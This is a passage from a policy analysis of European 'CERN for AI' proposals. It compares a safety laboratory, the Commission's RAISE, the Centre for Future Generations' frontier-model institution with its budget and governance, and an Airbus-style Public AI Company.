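This is a good argument for scale, but a weaker one for a treaty, since all four of its examples are companies. The Centre for Future Generations also reports that CERN has attracted 70% of the world's leading particle physicists. Much of that must be because physicists who want to work with the most powerful collider have no alternative to CERN. An AI researcher can choose among several companies with more chips and higher pay than a public laboratory is likely to offer. A public AI laboratory would therefore face much more competition than CERN or the early BBC faced in what they did best. It would also need a larger budget than CERN's, because CERN's annual income from its members would not pay for a single leading frontier model if one costs $2 billion.

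The safety laboratory faces a further difficulty because safety is partly a question of values. Governments may agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is offensive or a hiring tool is fair, so another experiment may not settle the matter as it could in a dispute over a particle's mass. Tests on a model alone would also miss some harms that appear only when a hospital or a bank puts it to use.

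Jones proposes bringing in other disciplines from the start and letting a representative sample of people help decide what counts as safe. That would help with legitimacy, though 25 governments might not accept the sample's decisions. A simpler arrangement seems more promising, in which the laboratory measures how often a model gives dangerous instructions or treats two groups differently, and each government sets its own limits. This would leave out many of the social harms that Jones wants the laboratory to cover, but the Council would not have to vote on them.

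Dependence on companies for access is probably the most serious objection to a safety laboratory. If access is voluntary, a company can end it when the findings become embarrassing. Jones also worries that the laboratory would learn of developments late, that good researchers would not want to work behind the frontier, and that safety experts who left the companies would no longer know what was happening inside them. He replies that an intergovernmental body might be unusually well placed to negotiate access, and that its many member states would make it harder for one company to capture.

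CERN's staffing offers a partial solution to the problem of distance. In 2017 it had about 3,200 employees and fellows, and about 13,000 associated scientists, engineers and technicians who kept their links to a home institution (CERN, 2017). Company researchers could similarly spend a year or two at a safety laboratory. They would bring current knowledge, but their next salary would depend on the firms they were examining. Secondments also wouldn't secure access, which member states would need to make a legal condition of selling AI in their markets. A treaty might help them agree on such a law, but access would depend mainly on the law itself.

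The rivalry between the United States and China, where most leading AI companies are based, is another obstacle. Jones thinks founding an international body is arguably harder now than just after the Second World War. CERN's history gives some reason for hope. It started during the Cold War without either superpower, and communist Yugoslavia was among the founders. Neither the United States nor China is a member today, but both have cooperation agreements with CERN, and the United States is an observer for the LHC.

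How much this helps depends on the laboratory's purpose. A European research centre doesn't need the United States or China as members, and rivalry between those two countries is one reason for wanting it, but a safety laboratory without them would have no authority over the companies whose models matter most. Cooperation was also easier in particle physics because nobody expected the results to decide a war or make a fortune. Even so, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

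### What the Commission has called a CERN for AI

Since Ursula von der Leyen's promise of July 2024, the European Commission has applied the CERN comparison to several projects. Hoos and Irgens object that none of these projects, including the planned AI gigafactories (large computing centres), resembles CERN. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the most direct response to the promise. *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), on the Commission's EURAXESS site, describes RAISE as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI.'"

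RAISE aims to support research on AI itself and to help scientists in every discipline use it. The Commission launched a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025), the pilot's core was €107 million in research grants, including about €30 million each for scientific AI models, a doctoral network and laboratory automation. Maria Cristina Russo, a Commission director, said there would be no new physical institute and that RAISE was about "connecting the dots" between scientists who already have posts elsewhere.

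The Frontier AI Initiative was closer to a laboratory. Its sponsors, France, Germany and the Commission, wanted it to develop frontier models and to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. Once private investors were ready, they would take over successful projects. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) has the same three sponsors plus five more countries. It is probably the same plan under a new name, and if so it arrived at least eight months late.

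The table applies CAIRNE's six features to both projects.

| Feature of CERN | RAISE | Frontier AI Initiative, and EFAI as launched |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | No: a Commission programme | No: a non-profit under EU law |
| Public money only, independent of industry | No: companies pledge resources | No: private partners fund part of it |
| A political and a scientific delegate from each country | Still open in the 2025 strategy | Still open in the original plan |
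| Large, long-term funding | €107 million for a pilot | Over €1 billion, with commitments for five years |
| One site | No: a virtual institute | A dedicated laboratory |
| Scientists circulate and return home | Yes: fellowships, doctoral networks and exchanges | Main aim is to keep talent in Europe |

So Hoos and Irgens are right about the name. RAISE clearly has only one of the six features, the circulation of researchers. EFAI is closer to CERN in money and concentration but differs in ownership. The Élysée reports that private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million, and that the legal form will be an EDIC, a type of consortium that EU countries can form with the Commission's approval. The Centre for Future Generations also advised the planners of the Frontier AI Initiative to move away from decisions by consensus, which CERN's Council prefers.

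A project can be useful without resembling CERN. If the aim is, as Russo put it, for a biologist in Copenhagen and a climate scientist in Warsaw to have better AI tools, a network may serve them better than a building in one city. The stronger criticism of RAISE is that it is small and vague. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the AI industry, attended three sessions on RAISE at the Copenhagen summit and told Science|Business that he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". He thinks EU investments in AI are usually 10 to 100 times too small. The heads of two university associations were more supportive, but they too wanted much more money or a guarantee that the funding would last. In *The RAISE trilemma*, Max Reddel of the think tank Centre for Future Generations complained that the strategy tried to do too many things at once, and wanted the Commission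 to choose between giving academics computing power, funding ambitious projects through an innovation agency, and building a real frontier laboratory.

RAISE also weakens the common argument that treaties take too long. Science|Business reported that much of the RAISE money might not reach projects until 2028 or 2029. That would be four to five years after von der Leyen's promise, about as long as CERN's founders needed to get from de Broglie's message to a working treaty. But treaties are slow to amend. The CERN Council recommended amendments to the convention in December 1967, and they entered into force in January 1971. An AI laboratory would need a broadly worded mission so that it could change direction without asking every parliament. EU grants have a similar problem. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning expert at EMBL, pointed out that projects running in 2025 had fixed their plans before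 ChatGPT existed and had little freedom to change them.

By October 2026 RAISE had grown mostly as a meeting place. At a summit in Dublin, the Commission launched three online platforms and a scheme for companies and foundations to pledge money, computing, software or data. The first to pledge included Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy* (Chiang Jurado, 2026) describes RAISE at this stage as focused on finding out what researchers need. The Commission has left RAISE's long-term form and funding to the EU budget that starts in 2028.

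### The real CERN and Mistral

CERN itself is now helping to build a large AI model. On 15 October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with the French AI company Mistral, and the two announced their partnership under RAISE. They want to develop what CERN calls the first foundation model for collider physics, a large model that scientists can adapt to many tasks. Physicists now use a chain of specialised programs to work out from a detector's signals which particles a collision produced. The new model would learn the whole chain from billions of simulated collisions. Physicists could also use it to spot unexpected signals and compare designs for future detectors.

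CERN has an obvious need for this. It already stores about a million terabytes of data from LHC experiments, and an upgrade due around 2030 will increase the number of collisions tenfold. It also has long experience with machine learning and large-scale computing, yet it went to a company to train a very large model. That suggests a more modest role for a treaty laboratory, supplying scientific data and hard problems to developers who already know how to train models. But this is only one case, and CERN's mission is physics, so it had little reason to build its own model-training team.

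The partnership will also test how CERN's duty to publish works with a commercial partner. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said the aim was to develop AI that can serve all physicists "and be shared". Mistral releases many of its own models with open weights, so the two may easily agree on this, but so far there is only a statement of intent.

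## A CERN for AI built to develop frontier models

The Centre for Future Generations uses the CERN name for an institution that would train general-purpose AI models, try to reach the frontier and charge companies for some of the results. This is quite different from CAIRNE's research centre or a shared safety laboratory. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, September 2024) sets out the costs and main features. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) works out the research structure, governance, membership and legal form. All four people who wrote the 2024 report also worked on the 2025 one, so the later report isn't independent confirmation of the earlier figures.

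Reddel and Pataki complain in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that previous proposals focused too narrowly on AI in science and academia. The Commission's scientific advisers proposed an institute with that focus, the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science. According to Science|Business, it would give academic researchers computing power, data and training.

The Centre's institution would aim to build "trustworthy" general-purpose AI, meaning models that are reliable and whose workings people can understand. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that hospitals and manufacturers will hold back from using AI until they have such models. They cite a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it. But the finding is a correlation, and using AI may itself lead organisations to trust it.

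### The budget and the chips

Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Their detailed estimate comes to €31.5 billion.

| Item | Cost over three years | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | Mark-ups of 28% within racks and 15% between them |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
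| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with equipment 80% in use |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

Two of these figures don't quite follow from the assumptions. The mark-ups should come to about €5.6 billion and the energy to about €0.9 billion. The differences nearly cancel, so the total barely changes.

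Each GB200 superchip contains two of Nvidia's B200 AI chips, so the institution's 200,000 superchips would contain 400,000 chips. Juijn and colleagues want them on no more than five campuses, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, and long distances slow this down. With five campuses, each would have 40,000 superchips, which they thought was enough for models like those the leading companies were developing in 2024. By comparison, EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, had about 32,000 AI chips, most of them older, across all eight of its supercomputers. The figure of 200,000 superchips was meant to match the leading companies by 2026, but it was based on their plans in 2024.

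The authors call this large investment the conservative option. They argue that the best models take most of the customers, so a cheaper effort would produce a model that hardly anyone used. They support this with a graph of investment against returns, but its values are only illustrative. They also say that if the research fails, the institution could rent out its computers to recover some of the money. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years, so if the failure took several years to become clear, the institution would probably recover much less than the purchase price.

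The institution would cost about €10.5 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of the average annual budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Juijn and colleagues accept that the EU cannot simply move that much money from elsewhere in its budget. They consider joint borrowing, as the EU did during the pandemic, or pooled contributions from the Commission, governments and companies. The institution could later earn income by licensing models and renting out spare computing power. Reddel and Pataki suggest a shareholder system that would pay dividends to members.

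Renting chips from foreign cloud companies would require less money upfront, but Juijn and colleagues reject it as the main approach because it would leave Europe dependent on those companies. Their plan would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign companies but not end it, because 41% of the budget would be spent on an American company's chips.

### Several research bets at once

Juijn and colleagues don't want Europe to compete with American companies using the companies' own methods. The companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of confidential improvements. They also tend to copy each other, so if their shared approach can't produce trustworthy AI, they will probably all fail together. The institution would therefore run three to ten programmes in parallel on approaches that the companies neglect. The examples include:

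- neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with formal reasoning;
- systems with mathematical guarantees that they will stay within set limits;
- "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning so that their behaviour is easier to predict;
- mechanistic interpretability, which Juijn and colleagues think now needs a lot of computing power to make further progress.

The institution could also train conventional large models, for their economic value and to gain experience. In the 2025 design, programmes could cover basic science, large-scale models, applications or hardware. At least 25% of computing and staff spending would go to basic science. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest the effort could be worthwhile even if only about 10% of programmes met their goals.

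With so few programmes, that success rate would be risky. If ten programmes each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 35% chance that none succeeded, and with three programmes it would be 73%. Adding programmes would reduce this risk but leave fewer chips for each. An equal split among ten would give each 20,000 superchips, half the number on one of the five campuses. The leadership would probably have to start most programmes small, then move chips to the few that worked and close the others.

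Leicht's *The Moonshot*, though not a response to this plan, takes nearly the opposite view of how to pursue sovereignty. It argues that a country that wants its own frontier AI must compete on methods already known to work, and that middle powers are not set up to do so. This seems right if the aim is to have a substitute for American models within a few years, because untested methods may produce nothing usable. Copying the companies would add much less if the goal is more trustworthy AI. The Centre has both aims and would build conventional models as a hedge, but these would compete with the riskier research for chips.

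### Programme directors on the ARPA model

Petropoulos and colleagues borrow ideas for managing research from ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, which created the forerunner of the internet. ARPA mostly pays other organisations to do research. It gives a programme director a difficult problem, a budget and a time limit, and lets the director choose which universities and companies to fund. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended this model in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness.

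At the Centre's institution, a new programme director would spend three months on probation, refining a plan with a panel of independent experts. The plan would have to set out a strategy, the resources required, measures of success and checkpoints. If the leadership approved it, the director would have wide freedom to award grants, set challenges and choose partners, and the programme would run for five to seven years. A separate group of "systems engineers" would connect the programmes and look for practical uses of their results.

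The evidence for ARPA's method is mostly its list of famous inventions. The UK founded its version, ARIA, in 2023, and Germany's SPRIND gained similar freedoms only that December, so it is too early to judge either by results, as Petropoulos and colleagues concede. In its 2025 submission on RAISE, the Centre for Future Generations cited an evaluation that found SPRIND faster and more dynamic than traditional funders. This supports the claim that agencies like ARPA are less bureaucratic, but doesn't yet show that they produce more breakthroughs.

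The Centre's programmes would also be very large. If there were ten, the average one would cost about €1 billion a year, more than a quarter of DARPA's whole budget, which Petropoulos and colleagues put at $4.1 billion. Governments may find it much harder to tolerate failure in programmes that expensive.

### Work inside and outside the central laboratory

ARPA avoids employing researchers full-time, which suits projects that several universities can share. Training a large model takes a team that works closely together for years, and some of the team's findings could help attackers. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore add in-house teams modelled on "focused research organisations", in which full-time staff work on one technical problem.

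Whether a programme ran in-house or through outside partners would depend largely on security. Sensitive work, such as AI for cybersecurity, would almost always stay in-house. Most other programmes would fund outside partners, though some might need an in-house team for practical reasons. Juijn and colleagues want a single hub for researchers in a well-connected city, and computing campuses wherever there is enough land and clean power.

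A central laboratory with campuses in other countries is a sensible political compromise, because countries that didn't get the laboratory could still host a campus or receive research money. But this may not satisfy them, since the most important models and the best-paid jobs would probably be at the central laboratory.

### Leaders and pay

Staff would cost €1.5 billion a year, more than CERN, which has roughly the same number of employees, receives from all its members. The average of €500,000 a person is about four times what Jackson allowed for the British AI Corporation. Juijn and colleagues think well-known scientists would attract other researchers, as Geoffrey Irving did at the UK's AI safety institute and Paul Christiano at the American one. They expect the head of infrastructure to come from a large technology company, because few people in the public sector have built computing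 clusters of this size.

In the 2025 version, an executive director would lead four other directors, responsible for research, infrastructure, security and operations, and could appoint and dismiss them. The leadership would need the governing board's permission to add layers of management above the programme directors.

### Boards and members

Member governments would control the institution through a Member Representative Board. Each country would nominate one political representative, and the Commission might have a seat with a casting vote. Each country's voting weight would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions about scaling up or releasing models. It would receive quarterly reports but stay out of daily work. Petropoulos and colleagues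 prefer openly political representatives to a board of scientists or industry leaders, because they think such a board would look neutral but leave room for hidden influence.

Two expert boards would advise the governments:

- The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the institution was keeping to its purpose, and would publish parts of its audits. It would also write a plan for adding new checks once AI reached certain levels of capability.
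- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which programmes to scale up and which models to release. It would help the leadership write a safety and security framework, and audit whether staff followed it.

The Scaling and Deployment Board's independence looks weak because it would help write the safety rules, share responsibility for daily compliance with the director of security, and also audit the outcome. A separate auditor would be an easy improvement. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors. This would protect them from the executive director, but it could also produce a board of like-minded people unless governments were willing to reject candidates.

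The founders would be EU countries, the non-EU members of the European Economic Area (EEA), such as Norway, and three trusted partners: the UK, Switzerland and Canada. London, Zurich and Toronto are major centres of AI research, the UK and Canada have AI safety institutes, and Canada has Mila, a leading academic AI institute. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. Both kinds of member would have to meet conditions, which might include democracy and the rule of law. The other members could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission.

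### Why the Centre favours a Joint Undertaking

Petropoulos and colleagues wanted a legal form that would let the institution pay competitive salaries and take money from the EU, governments and companies. The institution also had to be able to do commercial work, share benefits among contributors, admit non-EU countries as full members and start quickly, while staying under public control. The Centre commissioned a non-profit, The Good Lobby, to compare the legal forms of six institutions: CERN, Euratom (the European nuclear energy community), the European Research Council (ERC), EuroHPC, European Research Infrastructure Consortia (ERICs) and the Belgian chip research centre imec.

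The Good Lobby favoured a Joint Undertaking, the legal form of EuroHPC. The EU can create such a body under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run a research programme with partners. It can accept public and private money, support commercial applications and distribute profits if its governing board agrees. It can also set flexible terms of employment.

Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty like CERN's mainly because it would take too long. They also reject the ERC's form, because the ERC is not a separate legal entity and cannot do joint research with private partners. They don't explain why they reject the other three, but the likely reasons are fairly clear. Euratom also needed a treaty, EU rules largely restrict ERICs to non-commercial work, and imec is set up under one country's law.

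EuroHPC began operating ten months after its formal proposal, compared with about five years for CERN. This somewhat overstates the difference, because CERN's five years include the early political discussions. Seven governments had already signed a declaration on EuroHPC in March 2017, the year before the Commission proposed the Joint Undertaking. A Joint Undertaking is still probably much faster. The Commission proposes it and the EU's national ministers adopt the proposal, without ratification by each country's parliament. Petropoulos and colleagues incorrectly write that the Commission establishes these bodies.

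EuroHPC is a less encouraging precedent for hiring. The EU's auditors reported that it had recruited only 21 additional staff, bringing its total to 36, and had blamed a shortage of administrators and specialists. The Centre's plan needs 3,000 people. Petropoulos and colleagues respond that EuroHPC chose its restrictive hiring rules and that a new body could choose better ones. Governments would then have to agree to salaries far above those of their own officials.

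Membership for non-EU countries is also less secure than under a treaty. The UK takes part in EuroHPC through its association with EU research programmes, so a British or Canadian founding member might depend on a separate agreement with the EU. The founders of EFAI, the laboratory launched in Paris, eventually chose an EDIC, which was not among the six forms compared.

### What comes from CERN

| | The real CERN | The Centre's CERN for AI |
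|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fundamental physics | General-purpose AI, from basic research to commercial applications |
| Legal form | Treaty organisation | EU Joint Undertaking |
| Money | Mainly member states | EU, member states, companies, licences and computer rental |
| Members | 25 states, plus associates and observers | European countries and Canada, with full and partial members |
| Votes | One per state | Partly weighted by investment |
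| Delegates | Usually one official and one scientist per state | One political representative per state |
| Researchers | Mostly visitors from other institutions | Full-time teams and funded outside partners |
| Results | Published or made generally available | Open by default, with restrictions on risky models |
| Main location | One laboratory near Geneva | One research hub and up to five computing campuses |

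The Centre would copy CERN's pooled funding, central laboratory and levels of membership, and some researchers are expected to take new skills back to their home institutions. Its funding is also meant to be as stable as CERN's. Petropoulos and colleagues say that CERN's members commit for at least seven years, but this seems to refer to an expired restriction on leaving during the early years of CERN's convention.

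Most of the rest of the plan does not come from CERN. It takes its research management from ARPA and its division between political strategy and daily management from the European Space Agency. Its pay and computing budget are closer to those of an AI company. The plan also lacks at least three of CAIRNE's six features, since it has no treaty, takes money from industry and gives each country only a political representative. These departures seem reasonable for an institution that has to move quickly and sell products, but they make CERN's success only weak evidence that this design would work.

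### Critics and replies

The Australian AI professor Toby Walsh apparently objected that the people who wrote the plan were not established AI researchers. The source for this is a reply by Konrad Seifert, who calls it a myth that academic credentials are a test of good ideas. Seifert argues that Louis de Broglie lent CERN his famous name, while the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi did most of the work of persuading governments and scientists.

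Amaldi is an odd example to use against credentials, since he had worked in Enrico Fermi's research group and was the leading figure in Italian physics after the war. Seifert also admits that the account is a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research. But Walsh's objection, at least as Seifert presents it, doesn't identify a mistake in the design. People without a research record in AI can compare legal forms or calculate the price of a data centre. It is less clear that they can judge which neglected research methods deserve billions of euros, but the plan leaves those choices to scientists the institution would hire.

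After the Commission announced its InvestAI programme, Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, urged the EU to make the most of EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel" (Research Professional News, *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, 2025). Juijn and colleagues had already argued that EuroHPC spreads its money too widely and that its funding rules limit any single supercomputer to about 5,000 of the newest superchips.

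The Centre has since moved some way towards Koski's position. In its submission on RAISE, it asked for a research hub that would use the public share of computing power at the EU's planned AI gigafactories, and could start on smaller or rented machines. In its response to the Frontier AI Initiative, it also left large-scale computing to the gigafactories. On the 2024 figures, removing the data centres would cut the three-year cost from €31.5 billion to about €7 billion, if the institution still paid for energy but got the computing time free.

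Neither document revises the €30–35 billion estimate, which Petropoulos and colleagues had repeated in early 2025. A later paper from the Centre for Future Generations still recommends a jointly governed CERN for AI with "frontier-scale compute". The estimate is probably now too low, since the Centre says the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. According to the Centre's *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, Arq, an independent foundation led by Max Reddel, has taken over this work, so any new estimate may come from there.

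In The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024), Pataki warned that the institution might be the EU's last opportunity to catch up. More than two years later, the closest equivalent is EFAI. Its initial funding, which Telecompaper puts at just over €1 billion, would pay the staff in the Centre's original plan for about eight months.

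## A multinational company modelled on Airbus

Of the four older institutions, Airbus had the starting position most like a public AI developer's today. It had to sell an expensive product against American companies that already led the market, and it took twenty years to make an operating profit. Europeans have since wanted to copy it in many industries, as reflected in the title of *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration*, a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Mateo Valero, head of Barcelona's supercomputing centre, and a co-author called for an AI version, an "AIbus", in El País in April 2024. The fullest proposal came in August 2025 from Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle. Their case depends on why Airbus succeeded and whether the same causes would work for AI.

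### How Airbus began

In 1965 the French, British and West German governments set up a working group on a wide-body airliner. Two years later they agreed to pay the entire cost of developing it, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. Britain pulled out in April 1969, and France and West Germany went ahead the next month. The British company Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings as a supplier. In December 1970 French and German manufacturers founded Airbus Industrie. Spain soon joined, and Britain returned in 1979. The main French and German partners then owned 37.9% each, British Aerospace 20% and Spain's CASA 4.2%.

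Airbus Industrie managed and sold the aircraft, but its owners designed and built most of the parts. This made them its suppliers as well, so each had a reason to charge as much as it could for its share of the work.

The partners divided that work by country. For the first aircraft, the A300, France made the cockpit, the control systems and part of the fuselage, and West Germany made other fuselage sections. Britain made the main wings, the Netherlands made the flaps and spoilers, and Spain made the horizontal tail. Workers in Toulouse assembled the aircraft. American Compass (2023), a US think tank that favours industrial policy, explains that the governments expected this supply chain to preserve their countries' industrial capacity. Work share is the practice of giving each member country tasks in proportion to what it pays in.

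The A300 entered service with Air France in May 1974 but sold badly at first. Airbus won almost no new orders in 1976, and finished aircraft stood unsold in Toulouse. In 1977 Airbus lent four A300s to the American carrier Eastern Air Lines for a six-month trial, and Eastern ordered 23 the following year. The smaller A320, which entered service in 1988, became the best-selling airliner ever, with nearly 13,000 built by October 2026.

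Works in Progress attributes this success mainly to attention to customers. State money alone didn't guarantee it. The VFW 614, a German short-haul jet of the same period, found few buyers because airlines preferred cheap propeller aircraft for short routes. The project collapsed when state aid ended in 1977.

### Launch aid

Governments paid for much of this through launch aid, which is a loan to develop a product, repaid only if the product sells. Suppose a government lends €1 billion and asks for €2.5 million per aircraft delivered. Leaving interest aside, it recovers the loan after 400 deliveries. If Airbus delivers 600 aircraft, the government makes €500 million, and if Airbus delivers only 100, the government loses €750 million. A bank would charge heavily for that risk, but governments lent on better terms than the market offered.

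American Compass puts total launch aid to Airbus at more than $22 billion by 2018. That is the amount lent, so the net cost to taxpayers was lower. The loans also gave Airbus time to reach its first operating profit, which came only in 1990.

### One company, and the A380

In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into a single group, EADS, which is now called Airbus. The merger reduced the conflict between owners and suppliers but did not end national bargaining. EADS had two chief executives, one French and one German, until 2007. The Spanish business school IESE (2011) warned that economic nationalism could stop Airbus from bringing in new partners or moving work outside Europe.

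The A380, a double-deck airliner for more than 500 passengers, showed how expensive the division of work could be. AviationPros' *Airbus Learning the Hard Way about the Strings Attached to Government Money*, a column from the time, reported that the project was two years late and $2 billion over budget, and blamed partners who cared more about each country's share than about sales. One direct cause was that German and French engineers used incompatible versions of the same design software, so wiring made in Hamburg did not fit the aircraft in Toulouse.

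Work share explains the delay better than it explains the A380's commercial failure. Airlines increasingly preferred smaller twin-engine aircraft, and Airbus delivered the last of only 251 A380s in 2021. The A320 also has parts from several countries, so a project can succeed despite work share if the product suits the market. More recently, Airbus and the French company Dassault spent years arguing over who should lead FCAS, a fighter jet for France, Germany and Spain. Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that the project had collapsed by June 2026, when an Airbus-led group launched a German-backed alternative.

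The French, German and Spanish governments together own about 26% of Airbus today. An AI company that followed the whole of Airbus's history would therefore probably end up mostly privately owned. It would then fail the test against later private ownership in the Public AI Network's white paper, which Jackson helped to write.

### The subsidy dispute

Launch aid also started a long trade dispute. The United States filed a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004, and in 2005 the EU filed one over support for Boeing. The WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019, and a year later allowed the EU to put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. Some of the goods had no connection to aircraft, and Air Freight News' *US and EU near deadline on $11.5 billion tariffs* gives cheese, tobacco and spirits as examples. According to the European Commission's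 *EU-US Disputes on Large Civil Aircraft*, businesses on both sides paid more than $3.3 billion in duties.

In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years and agreed on principles for financing new aircraft, under terms published by the US trade representative's office (USTR 2021). The truce looked shaky within weeks of its planned expiry in July 2026. On 29 June the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced €3 billion in loans to Airbus, the bank's largest corporate loan ever. Hepher and Shepardson report in *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* that this came four days after the EU decided to extend the truce. The bank calls it a normal loan that carries interest.

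In October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office still had no details of the loan and that the loan risked breaking the 2021 deal. Rogelberg warns in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (2026) that the dispute could also endanger the wider US-EU trade agreement. The EU rejects the complaint and says it remains committed to the 2021 deal, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026).

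A publicly backed AI company might avoid a WTO case like the one over Airbus subsidies, because the WTO's detailed subsidy rules cover goods, and access to a model over the internet is a service. This offers only modest protection, since the Trump administration has imposed many tariffs without going through the WTO, and Hepher and Shepardson describe it as reluctant to use the WTO at all.

### Whether Airbus was worth the money

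The main economic study is by Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*. They estimated what would have happened without Airbus using a calibrated simulation, a model whose parameters are set to fit known facts about the market. They chose this method partly because reliable accounts for Airbus did not exist.

Ten years later Paul Seabright summarised the results in a short paper in *National and European Champions*. Airbus was likely to earn a comfortable return on the public money invested in it, but most of this gain came out of profits Boeing would otherwise have made. Consumers gained only modestly. Competition from Airbus pushed prices down, but dividing the market left each manufacturer building fewer aircraft and losing some economies of scale. Airbus also weakened the third manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing took over in 1997.

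Launch aid seems to have made sense for Europe, though Seabright thinks such subsidy wars are self-defeating for the world as a whole. He adds that Europe's gain may be smaller than politicians think, because Airbus has many American subcontractors and Boeing has many European ones.

Governments that want an AI company to move profits and jobs from American companies to their own can cite Airbus as evidence. The evidence is much weaker for the argument Tan and colleagues mostly make, which rests on public goods and wide public benefit, because the Airbus study found only a small gain for customers. An open-weight model could do better, but the evidence for that would have to come from outside aviation.

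Seabright also considers Airbus a special case. Aircraft manufacturing has high fixed costs, unit costs that fall steeply with volume, and products that differ less than those of most advanced industries. Airlines want aircraft that carry a given number of people a given distance safely, quickly and with little fuel. A manufacturer can largely meet that need by spending money on it for long enough, so sustained government funding may help. By contrast, Seabright lists most kinds of software among the industries where firms come and go and flexibility matters more than commitment.

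AI models fit Seabright's description of aircraft better than ordinary software does, because pre-training has a very high fixed cost and the leading general-purpose models do roughly similar things. But AI methods change quickly, so an AI developer needs both the patience of Airbus and the flexibility that Seabright thinks Airbus could do without.

He also warned that politicians are much worse than private investors at ending bad projects, though he found no good evidence that they are worse at choosing them. This matters because replacing weak businesses is a large part of economic growth. In British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992, half of the growth in labour productivity came from more productive plants replacing less productive ones.

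Seabright (2011) returned to the subject in *The Hidden Costs of Political Sponsorship of Industrial Firms*, a chapter that Tan and colleagues cite when they mention the A380's failure. The book's editors, Falck, Gollier and Woessmann (2011), conclude in *Industrial Policy for National Champions* that it is difficult to make a general case for national champions on purely economic grounds, and that politics best explains these policies.

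### Five ways to get AI

Tan and colleagues address middle powers, countries other than the United States and China with real but limited capacity in AI. They list five ways such a country can now get advanced AI and find a fault in each.

| Route | Competitive with the leading models? | Public value? | National control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to private models, such as OpenAI's | Yes | No: companies keep most of the value | No |
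| Use foreign open models, such as DeepSeek's | Partly: cheap but not the best | Yes | Partly: others still make them abroad |
| Back national companies, such as Mistral | Partly: some business customers, but weak in consumer products and pre-training | Partly: wider benefits, but no public accountability | Partly: a foreign company may buy them |
| Fund a national laboratory, such as Swiss AI | No: some use in the public sector | Yes | Yes |
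| Fund research consortia, such as OpenEuroLLM | No: wrong incentives and little capital | Yes | Yes |

National laboratories and research consortia do well on everything except competitiveness. The laboratories often have excellent supercomputers, but Tan and colleagues say these institutions lack risk capital and people who can turn research into products, and worry more about copyright than companies do. As a result, few people use their models.

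The brief also classifies proposals for a CERN for AI as research consortia. This label fits CAIRNE's research centre better than the Centre for Future Generations' plan, which has a far larger budget and includes commercial products.

### The Public AI Company

Tan and colleagues want middle powers to combine their existing efforts in a Public AI Company. They name ten possible members: Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. Each country would choose at least one "national entity" already very good at some part of AI development. This entity could be a private company such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, a regional coalition or a new partnership.

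The joint company would do the work that benefits most from scale. It would pre-train models, pool computing power and expertise, and run one brand and one product. Software developers would access its models through a single programming interface (API) instead of twenty national ones.

The national entities would adapt the shared model to their own languages, cultures and data, run it in local data centres, and deal with the public and politicians. Tan and colleagues compare them to flag carriers, the national airlines that buy and fly Airbus aircraft. A Spanish AI Company would be the counterpart of Iberia, and a Japanese one the counterpart of Japan Airlines. Each entity would own the versions it adapted. Some would also help with pre-training, much as the Airbus partners made parts.

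This division makes sense for countries that care about language and local control, because adapting a model costs far less than pre-training one. But it would recreate the conflict of interest at Airbus Industrie. A company like Mistral would part-own the Public AI Company, might sell services to it, and would presumably still compete with it for business customers. Mistral's investors would want to know why it should put its best work into the shared model.

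Tan and colleagues leave the legal form open. They mention a merger like Airbus's, a cooperative like the early Visa card network and a loose federation, but expect that something new would fit best. Governments could buy shares, promise in advance to use the product in public services, or give the national entities privileged access to public data and computers. The company's leaders would base commercial decisions on customers' needs.

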